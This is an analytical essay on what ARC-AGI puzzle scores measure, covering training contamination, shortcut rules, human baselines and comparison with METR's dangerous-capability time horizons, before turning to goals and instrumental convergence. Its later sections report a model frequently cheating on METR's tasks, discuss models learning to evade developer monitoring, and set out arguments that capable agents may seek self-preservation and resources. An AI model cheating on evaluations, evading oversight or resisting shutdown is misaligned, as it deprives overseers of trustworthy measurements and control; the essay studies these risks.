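NVARC's winning 2025 entry used more artificial training data than the ARChitects' 2024 entry. Hackett argues in *The biggest mistake in AI research* that NVARC's entry was therefore probably less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

NVARC's entry may have learned no more efficiently than the 2024 entry, but the extra data doesn't prove this. The 2024 entry scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and NVARC's scored 24%, so the denominator of Chollet's formula would have had to grow about eightfold to cancel the gain. Eight times as many puzzles might not increase it that much, because his measure of experience doesn't count anything the system has already absorbed. Nobody has calculated these quantities for either entry, so we don't know which learned more efficiently.

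Companies have also trained commercial models on ARC puzzles. OpenAI used 300 public tasks to train o3-preview, and Anthropic reportedly used public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026, *PotARCin*). The ARC organisers found signs that Google's Gemini 3 was trained on ARC puzzles too. Their testing software sends each grid as bare digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, yet *ARC Prize 2025* quotes the model's reasoning as "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which correctly matches the digits to ARC's colours.

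The organisers conclude that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They call this a new kind of overfitting but could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the score. The colour code is weak evidence of how much the score rose, since a model could learn the code from web pages about ARC without practising on any puzzles.

A better test is to change the symbols that encode the puzzles and see whether the score falls. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks with the ten digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. Averaged over two runs, the model's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

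Some of this drop may have nothing to do with ARC, because models see far more tables of digits than tables of punctuation marks. But the test detects only reliance on the digits. A model that had practised on thousands of hole-filling puzzles would still benefit from that practice when the holes were made of "&" signs. The 14-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 therefore does not measure how much training on ARC raises scores.

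### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also draw the right grid using a rule that would fail on the next grid. Beger and colleagues' main experiment used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". They had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 draw the output and state the rule in words. Members of the team then judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the demonstrations in some other way, or did not fit them at all.

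In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to sort the least frequent values numerically and return the second smallest. This fitted the demonstrations and happened to produce the right answer, but the rule depends on which digit stands for which colour, and that choice is arbitrary.

With access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than people's average of 73%. About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The difference is probably real, but the comparison favours people a little. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with right answers, and excluding those brings the human figure closer to 10%. People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits. Nobody has tested whether people who saw digits would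 use similar tricks.

A stated rule may also differ from how the model found its answer. To check this, the team compared rules with grids, and the two agreed in over 90% of the cases it examined.

Most ARC tasks have a single test input, so a shortcut has to work only once. Mondorf and colleagues gave each of their puzzles ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. With one test input per puzzle, it would have scored about 63%. A failure doesn't always mean the model had the wrong rule, because one miscopied cell also makes an answer wrong. Still, a system that has learned a rule should be able to apply it more than once, and the ordinary ARC score barely tests this.

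### Five uses of one rule

The PotARCin benchmark, which Beger and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether a model can do anything with a rule besides draw the next grid. The model sees the demonstrations of an ARC task and then has to do five things, each in a separate conversation:

- write a program that applies the rule to any suitable input
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule
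- make up a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output to an input that would produce it

The team tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new tasks that they wrote by hand:

| Model | Public tasks, output grid | Public tasks, all five uses | New tasks, output grid | New tasks, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
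| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Kimi had the lowest ordinary score on the public tasks, but it did as well as Claude on all five uses together. Two models with similar ARC scores can also differ a lot in what they can do with the rules.

The large drop from one column to the next is partly arithmetic. A model that succeeds at each use 85% of the time will succeed at all five only 44% of the time if its failures are independent. To separate this effect from a real difference between the uses, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. At least one failure occurred in 25.5% of trials when the model tried five different uses once each, compared with 20.2% when it tried a single use five times. So most of the failures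 on these tasks came from general unreliability, and differences between the uses added only about five percentage points.

The paper claims that models contradict their own rules. It reports that when a model had written a correct program, its wrong answers to the other requests agreed with that program only 21% of the time. That figure was bound to be low, because a correct program disagrees with almost any wrong answer. How often those models went wrong on the other requests is more informative. By the paper's counts, on the public tasks, models that had written a correct program failed 16% of the time when making up a new pair and 10% of the time when working backwards. These are real lapses, though each conversation started afresh, so the model had to infer the rule again without seeing the program it had written.

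GPT-5.4's ordinary score fell by 53 points on the new tasks and Claude's by 24. The drop suggests that models rely on familiar puzzles, but these scores can't show how much of it comes from unfamiliarity, because the new tasks are also harder. The team places them somewhere between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, based on trials with a few colleagues and no formal human study. The models also ran at low reasoning effort. Turning off Claude's reasoning altogether cut its score for all five uses on the public tasks from 37.6% to 21.8%, so more reasoning might well raise the scores on new tasks.

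### Mistakes in reading the grid

Some failures happen before a model has tried to find a rule. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated perception from reasoning on three sets of picture puzzles similar to ARC. A model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the description could not include the rule. A model then tried to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures, and did much better than with the pictures alone. A weak model given a strong model's descriptions did nearly as well as the strong model by itself.

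The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of failures to perception. Better perception would probably fix a smaller share, because they assigned each failure to the first mistake in the chain, and perception comes first. If a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the perception failure. The figure also comes from tests that used pictures, whereas models usually receive ARC grids as digits.

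Beger and colleagues' 2025 study supports the same conclusion. When o3 received the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. Scores can therefore understate how often a model finds the intended rule, as well as overstate it when the model uses a shortcut.

Chollet assumed that every ARC solver would have certain priors, including the ability to divide a grid into objects. The low scores of models that lacked this ability probably understated how well they could learn. When later models read grids better, their scores rose even if they were no better at learning from three examples. An improvement in perception that comes from training adds to the denominator of Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

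### Search, hidden tests and falling costs

Pfister and Jud attribute o3's result to trying many combinations of known operations. They add that ARC fixes the form of the answer in advance, as some combination of simple operations on a grid. In most practical problems, the hard part is first deciding which features of the situation matter and how to represent them. ARC's format already settles both, so a high score is no evidence that a system can make those decisions itself.

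They would test a system in worlds it has never encountered, such as a simulation of Mars in which it controls a robot and has to build a shelter. It would attempt each world only once. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024), Mitchell raised a related worry by comparing ARC with chess. Good human players examine few moves because they understand the position, whereas a computer can make up for poor understanding by examining millions.

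Chollet's 2019 formula leaves out computation, so heavy search does not lower a system's intelligence under it. Pfister and Jud use a different definition, under which a system is more intelligent if it achieves varied goals in varied worlds efficiently and with little knowledge. But their objection applies under either definition if people supplied the operations that the system combines, because those operations are priors.

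"Massive trialling" doesn't describe later models well. *ARC Prize 2025* gives the example of an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, which is barely enough to state one rule, though Google's more expensive Deep Think mode used 138,000 tokens on the same task. A language model also has to write out each rule it considers, and it can't write out many thousands for four cents, which is what DeepSeek's model cost per task in July 2026.

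But the falling cost strengthens the other objection. A model that finds the rule almost at once may be a better learner, or it may have met hundreds of similar rules in training. The search that o3-preview did during the test could have moved into the training of later models, and the cost per task doesn't include training.

Hidden test sets are the usual way to address worries about training data. They rule out the simplest explanation for a high score, that the model remembers the answers. The winning score of 91.25% on the private set in 2026 is especially convincing evidence against memorization, and other researchers can inspect the program that produced it, which they can't do with GPT-6.2.

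But a hidden task can still be of a familiar kind. The organisers now accept that a model can overfit to puzzles it has never seen if the public and private sets are too similar. Hackett explains how this undermines Chollet's requirement that the test be new to the developers as well as to the model. A developer who has studied the public tasks can imagine many of the hidden ones and generate practice material for them. A language model makes this easier because it has already been trained on a lot of text about visual puzzles and IQ tests.

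The organisers think reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know, provided that their training covered the general area, so they do not conclude that the progress was fake. They think human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge in the same way. Their reading of the scores is reasonable, but it describes learning within a familiar field, which is narrower than the general ability Chollet set out to measure.

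### Which people count as human level

"Human level" on ARC may refer to the score of an average person, a good solver, or a group of people whose successes are combined. The best data on human performance come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,729 paid online workers tried the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Each person did a tutorial puzzle and then received five tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit. About ten people tried each evaluation task.

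| Measure | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average, two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average, three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Solved by at least one person in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 listed the average person at 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. That figure is based on three attempts, but models get two, so people's two-attempt average of 60.2% is the fairer comparison. This average is uncertain because 242 of the 946 people who received evaluation tasks left before finishing. It would be 52.4% if they had failed every task they skipped and 65.4% if they had solved them all.

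An average of this kind combines people who performed very differently. A third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and a sixth solved none. They earned $10 for taking part and could win only $1 more for a correct answer, so some may not have tried very hard.

The organisers prefer to cite much higher human scores. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks, and the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 combines many people's successes. Counting a task as solved if any of ten people got it right is like giving a model ten separate tries and keeping any correct answer.

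The choice of baseline changes the date at which machines caught up by more than a year. On the public evaluation tasks, o3-preview scored 82.8% with six samples in December 2024, far above the average worker. GPT-5.2 Pro's 90.5% a year later was still below the two-person panel, and the leading models of late 2026 are about level with it at 98.5%. (The last three figures come from hidden tasks, which may differ in difficulty from the public ones.)

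The contest's 85% threshold is only weakly connected to human ability. Mitchell links it to the average human score of 84% in the 2021 study of forty easier tasks, but LeGris and colleagues found an average of 76.2% on all 400 of them.

Matching a human score doesn't show that a program learns as efficiently as a person either. The workers reached 60% after one practice puzzle, while the programs that first matched them had trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles. But the workers had spent decades looking at objects and patterns. Chollet chose puzzles that need only Core Knowledge so that this experience would matter less, but nobody has measured how much it still helps.

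### What prior exposure does not explain

The clearest evidence of real improvement comes from puzzles that did not exist when developers trained the models. On the 1,600 new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*, Qwen3-32B got 10.5% of the test grids right and the newer Qwen3.5-27B got 63.5%. Both models received the same three demonstrations, and neither had special software. Because the puzzles were new and the newer model is slightly smaller, neither memorised answers nor a larger network can account for the 53-point gap.

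The eight language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which had been public since 2023, and 31% on the new set. Familiarity with the original puzzles may explain some of the difference, but some of the new puzzles also display their answers in a more complicated way. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets, which suggests that the original ranking was mostly correct.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for signs that Qwen3.5-27B had formed general ideas about the puzzles. They recorded the network's internal activity after it had read the demonstrations, then compared puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, with puzzles that did not. The activity was more similar for puzzles that shared an operation 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 71.6%.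 The model therefore represents something about what a puzzle requires as well as how it looks, but the researchers have not shown that it uses this information to find its answer.

GPT-5.2's results with unfamiliar symbols also support the conclusion that language models have become much better at working out the rule of a new grid puzzle. It scored 65% on ARC-AGI-1 with those symbols, well below its usual score, but GPT-4o had scored only 5% on similar tasks with ordinary digits and no search.

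Newer models score higher on ARC, but it is much less certain that they need less experience to do so. The newer Qwen model may have been trained on far more ARC-like puzzles than the older one, and its developers have not published a count. Settling the question would require training an older and a newer design on the same data, which nobody has done with large commercial models.

CompressARC's scores come closest to measuring learning efficiency alone, because the system learns only from the puzzle it is solving. Practice on other puzzles can't have contributed to its 20% on ARC-AGI-1 or its 4% on ARC-AGI-2, though its designers' choices did. The leading commercial models score far higher, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from better learning and how much from what the models learned before the test.

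## ARC scores compared with tests of dangerous capability

o3's ARC result came too late to affect the main assessment in the *International AI Safety Report*, whose contributors had finished writing in December 2024. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025) reports that Bengio added a note asking for urgent research into what the trends behind o3 mean for safety. He therefore treated the result as a reason to look for evidence of danger.

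Later editions had more direct evidence. The press release for the 2026 edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, mentions an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, and underground marketplaces that sell ready-made AI attack tools.

According to ARC Prize, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published ARC scores on model cards, the documents that describe a model at release, by the end of 2025. But the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that call for stronger safeguards, focus on harm. OpenAI's framework has thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself, and defines none of them by an ARC score.

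ARC's organisers have used the benchmark to argue that fears about AI were exaggerated. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. ARC Prize later described the bill as a response to supposed "imminent danger" from training ever larger models, an approach that had barely raised ARC scores. Low scores are reassuring only if ARC scores track danger, and in that case rising scores are a reason for concern.

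### Why a rising score might be a warning

One argument for treating ARC scores as evidence of dangerous capability is that abilities tend to improve together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* measures how similarly two benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated orders) to 1 (the same order). The median is 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model that has improved at ARC has therefore probably improved at programming too, which could make it better at hacking.

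The other argument is about learning. Many claims that a model is safe rest on what it cannot do. When METR evaluated OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it considered whether the model could automate AI research or copy itself and run outside its developer's control. METR judged the risk low, partly because the model could not reliably complete long tasks. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that limited capability still did more than alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control.

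This kind of reasoning assumes that a model's limits stay roughly where the tests found them. A model that could learn an unfamiliar skill from a few examples might acquire an ability it lacked in testing after release, from documents it reads or from its own failed attempts. Its developer would then have to show that the model could not learn the skill, which is much harder than showing that it lacks the skill today.

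ARC is relevant to this second argument in principle because Chollet designed it to measure learning, but nobody has established that models with higher scores need less experience to learn something new. An ARC task also requires only one small rule, which the model doesn't need to retain afterward. Learning to break into a bank's network would require building up many skills and retaining them.

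### Testing for danger directly

Evaluators can also test dangerous abilities directly. In a typical cyber evaluation, the model has to break into a deliberately flawed program or network and retrieve hidden text. Biological evaluations are less direct because having the model make a real pathogen would be dangerous. Developers instead ask the model about laboratory problems that experts find difficult, or compare how well beginners plan an experiment with and without its help.

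METR measures something closer to autonomy. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Assemble tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The current suite has 228.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt them, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where this isn't possible, use an estimate.
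3. Give the model the same tasks and suitable tools, and run it six times on each.
4. Check the runs for cheating and correct the scores.
5. Fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and find where it crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which one can write as:

> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two points give a k of about 0.6, so the curve predicts that the model will complete 81% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by about a third.

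A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

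The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success. The people METR times have no background in the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which an experienced colleague might do much faster.

The estimates are noisy, especially for the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 31 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more, and that METR had measured human times for five of those. Replacing the older suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut one GPT-4 version's horizon by 57%, with no change to the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the calculation lower the 50% horizons of recent models, though generally not beyond the published margins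 of error.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's older suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, and that companies train their models on similar work for commercial reasons. A similar objection applies to ARC, but it is less damaging to METR's test. Training on thousands of grid puzzles may produce a model that is good only at grid puzzles, while training on thousands of programming and security jobs produces a model that can do more of those jobs, some of which are dangerous.

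### Twelve models compared

The table compares ARC scores with METR's time horizons for models released over almost two years. The horizons are based on METR's 2026 suite and are listed by METR, Metavert and Wikipedia's *METR*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives the ARC scores for GPT-5.2, and Briefly's *OpenAI is clapping back at Google's Gemini 3 with a new GPT-5.2* gives Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-1 score. The three scores from 2026 are on the *ARC-AGI-2* page of the directory There's An AI For That. The other ARC scores come from ARC Prize.

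| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% | | 11 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | | 19 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | | 38 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 60.8% | 6.5% | 2.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 35.7% | 8.6% | 1.7 hours |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | 31% | 4.0 hours |
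| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | | 37.6% | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 86.2% | 52.9% | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 69.2% | 12.0 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | | 77.1% | 6.4 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | | 73.3% | 5.7 hours |

Developers' risk ratings are not directly comparable because each company has its own scale. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical, Anthropic numbers its safety levels, and Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for each kind of harm.

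The eight models with an ARC-AGI-1 score are in the same order by score and by time horizon, so the rank correlation is 1. This is slightly lucky, since o1 and Claude Opus 4 are less than a point apart on ARC-AGI-1.

For ARC-AGI-2, one ranks the eight models on each measure, squares the difference between each model's two ranks, and adds up the squares. With n models, the correlation is:

> 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

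Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ranks third of the eight on ARC-AGI-2 and first on horizon length, so its squared difference in rank is 2² = 4. The squared differences for all eight add up to 12, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 72/504, or 0.86.

Release order tracks the time horizon almost as closely as ARC scores do, so these figures are weaker evidence that ARC is a warning sign than they appear. The correlation between release order and the time horizon is 0.98 across the ARC-AGI-1 group and 0.81 across the ARC-AGI-2 group, compared with 0.86 for the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

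Any two abilities that developers keep improving will look related over a long enough period. A 2024 model is worse than a 2026 model at nearly everything, so it will score lower on both tests in almost any pair, even if the tests measure unrelated abilities. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, and cites METR's time horizons as an example because they go back to GPT-2 in 2019.

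Comparing models released close together removes much of this effect. Six models in the table came out between November 2025 and March 2026, and the correlation between their ARC-AGI-2 scores and time horizons is 0.71. Two unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least that well about 7% of the time. The two earliest of these models have the two lowest scores and the two shortest horizons, so some of the trend over time remains. Among the other four, the correlation is zero.

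The horizons of those four models are too uncertain for the zero to prove that the abilities are unrelated. METR's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3.1 to 12.8 hours for GPT-5.4, so the true order could easily be different. The two organisations also sometimes used different settings. METR tested GPT-5.2 at high effort, whereas its ARC-AGI-2 score of 52.9% is for extra-high effort.

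Models released earlier, between April and June 2025, give better evidence of a real connection. They are o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, an updated DeepSeek R1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this group, models that scored higher on ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles usually also had longer horizons on the programming tasks in METR's older suite, with a rank correlation of 0.83. A general rise in scores over time can't explain this, since the DeepSeek and Gemini models came out last and did worst on both tests.

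That does not make ARC a particularly good predictor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a blog summary of a paper by Epoch AI, reports that a typical benchmark accounts for about 62% of the variation in METR's horizons, and that a score combining many benchmarks does better. Some single benchmarks also did better than the typical one, but each shared at most 13 models with METR, so their better results were probably due to chance.

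### One ability or many

Researchers have studied why AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted sum of scores that best captures the differences between models. One such sum captured about half of the total variation. The weights of its main benchmarks were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a measure of general capability. A dozen benchmarks, not including ARC, accounted for 80% of the weight, and most of them tested science, mathematics or programming.

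A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component was called "Claudiness". The component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on programming agents.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large general component. In what it calls the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

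ARC's value as a warning depends a great deal on which of these explanations is right. In the deep world, where one general ability underlies performance on many tasks, a sudden rise in ARC scores would be a reason to expect new dangerous abilities, including some that nobody had trained for. In the contingent world, where scores rise together because developers train for many tasks at once, the same rise might mean only that developers had bought more puzzles for training. Hacking skills would probably still improve at around the same time, because the same companies are also training for programming, but a cyber evaluation would measure those skills directly.

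Other statistical studies differ on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two analyses from 2023, one that found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single ability. The results depend on which models and benchmarks a study includes, and on how noisy the scores are. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement noise in the overall scores. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar cases, which may have made its data look more orderly than they were.

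ARC does not fit well on any single scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, so one measure of difficulty can't apply to both people and AI. The ARC organisers deliberately choose tasks of this kind, which makes a low score less informative about a model's other abilities.

### Where ARC scores and danger diverge

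In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models because the company could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly more than the 8% scored by the Tiny Recursive Model, which can only fill in puzzle grids.

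ARC-AGI-1 would have been just as misleading. OpenAI's o3 scored 60.8% on it, against 35.7% for Claude Opus 4, yet OpenAI had concluded in April that o3 did not reach the High level in any category of its framework. The companies' thresholds differ, so this doesn't prove that Claude Opus 4 was more dangerous. METR's time horizons for the two models were within about 20 minutes of each other, so they would not have set Claude Opus 4 apart either.

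ARC is likely to miss biological risk because its tasks require only Core Knowledge, whereas help with a biological weapon consists largely of specialised knowledge, such as which laboratory technique to use and what to do when it fails. A model could have all of that knowledge and still be poor at solving ARC's coloured-grid puzzles.

A low score on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games, does not necessarily mean a model is weak, as GPT-5.6 Sol showed in 2026. ARC Prize lists it at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours even when cheating counted as failure, close to the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6.

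That estimate is shaky because GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the programming tasks. Its horizon was 71 hours if METR discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

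Models with similar scores on one version of ARC can also score very differently on another. In the autumn of 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of simple games, Inkling scored 2.55% and Claude 72.44%. If scores on two sets of grid puzzles can't predict how well a model will play simple games by the same designers, they are unlikely to predict how well it could attack a computer network.

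### When every leading model scores above 90%

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer separate the most capable models, whatever link they had with dangerous capability. The leading models are tied on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, the top four models released in November 2026 were within four tasks of one another out of 120. At that level, the standard error of a single score is about two points.

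How much a model reasons now affects its score more than which of the leading models it is. The *ARC-AGI-2* page of the site LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 86.7% with low effort and 93.8% with its best setting. That gap is about twice as wide as the one between the four leaders. The maximum setting scored slightly lower than the best one, at 92.5%.

METR's time horizon measure has reached a similar limit. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of 17.4 hours in April 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. As of early October, METR's page listed no horizon for any model released since.

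METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks for a different kind of evidence. METR wants to know how often a company's own AI agents have misbehaved, whether training might be hiding worse problems, whether those agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much they are speeding up the development of their successors. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that tests before release cannot establish whether a model is merely learning to evade the company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

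## ARC scores compared with evidence of goal pursuit

METR's list of evidence concerns what AI agents do when nobody has asked them to do it. ARC scores would bear on that only if solving the puzzles showed that a system had goals. Three situations are easy to confuse here:

- The tester states the goal. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the instructions tell the model to find the rule and produce the output grid.
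- The tester fixes a goal and hides it. On ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover what counts as winning.
- The system steers toward an outcome of its own across different situations, whether or not anyone asked for it.

A system would show evidence of having its own goal if it worked toward the same outcome in unrelated tasks, or kept pursuing that outcome after someone told it to stop. A grid puzzle can't provide either kind of evidence, because the exchange ends when the model answers.

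### What the 2019 definition leaves out

Chollet's formalism assumes that an intelligent system (IS) aims for high scores. Chollet writes, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." The evaluation runs only the finished skill program, without the system that wrote it, so whatever drove the system to learn plays no part in the result.

Suppose one system's goal is to please its users and another's is to control as many computers as possible. If they start with the same knowledge and learn the same tasks from the same examples, the formula gives them the same intelligence. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

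Chollet's formula has no term for goals, but this doesn't prove that learning efficiency and goals are unrelated. Miles per gallon has no term for a car's weight, yet heavy cars still tend to use more fuel. Similarly, the kinds of training that produce efficient learners might also tend to produce certain goals, and that link wouldn't show up in the formula. Bostrom also means something different by intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, so a result about that skill would not automatically apply to Chollet's learning efficiency.

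Some definitions of intelligence do mention goals. Chollet quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". But this definition too measures how well a system reaches goals, and doesn't specify which goals the system would adopt if given none.

### Chollet, Bengio and Bostrom on capability and goals

Chollet distinguishes intelligence from effective behaviour. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), he told Dwarkesh Patel that many insects have no intelligence, because their genes contain fixed programs that match responses to stimuli, and they get by without learning. Yet an insect pursues goals when it searches for food or flees from predators, so goal pursuit can exist with almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense. He has also argued that intelligence isn't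 dangerous in itself, because it only turns information into useful models, and that the danger depends on how people use it.

Yoshua Bengio also thinks an AI can be capable without being an agent, but he expects this only if developers build it that way. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would "explain the world from observations" instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories and another would use them to answer questions, both with estimates of uncertainty. Bengio and his colleagues warn that the leading companies are building agents instead, and that current training methods can give those agents goals nobody specified, such as self-preservation.

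One difficulty is that a little software can turn a question-answerer into an agent. The program that runs ARC-AGI-3 does this by sending a language model each screen of a game and carrying out the last action named in the model's written reply. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking which action would best bring about some outcome and then taking it. Whether a system is an agent therefore depends on how people connect it to the world as well as on how they trained it.

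Bostrom's other argument, instrumental convergence, explains why a capable agent might be dangerous even if its goal sounds harmless:

1. The system has a final goal, an outcome it is trying to bring about.
2. It is good at predicting the results of its actions and at planning.
3. For a wide range of final goals, the same few means are useful. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources.
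4. A capable system is therefore likely to seek those means, although nobody asked it to.

A system whose only goal is to prove theorems would benefit from more computers, and it couldn't prove theorems if someone switched it off.

ARC scores are relevant to the second step of the argument but not to the first. The move from the third step to the fourth can also be questioned, because a means can be useful without being worth the effort. A system meant to finish one small job gains little from extra resources, and it might also give weight to the rules it has to work under. But the argument works equally well whether the goal is the system's own or one that a user assigned, which matters for the incidents of 2026.

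Chollet and Bostrom agree that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Chollet finds this reassuring because he sees a capable system without goals as only a tool. Bostrom instead concludes that greater ability does not guarantee decent goals. Chollet's view was easier to accept when the best ARC solvers could only fill in grids, before companies began selling the top-scoring models as agents.

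### How the games work

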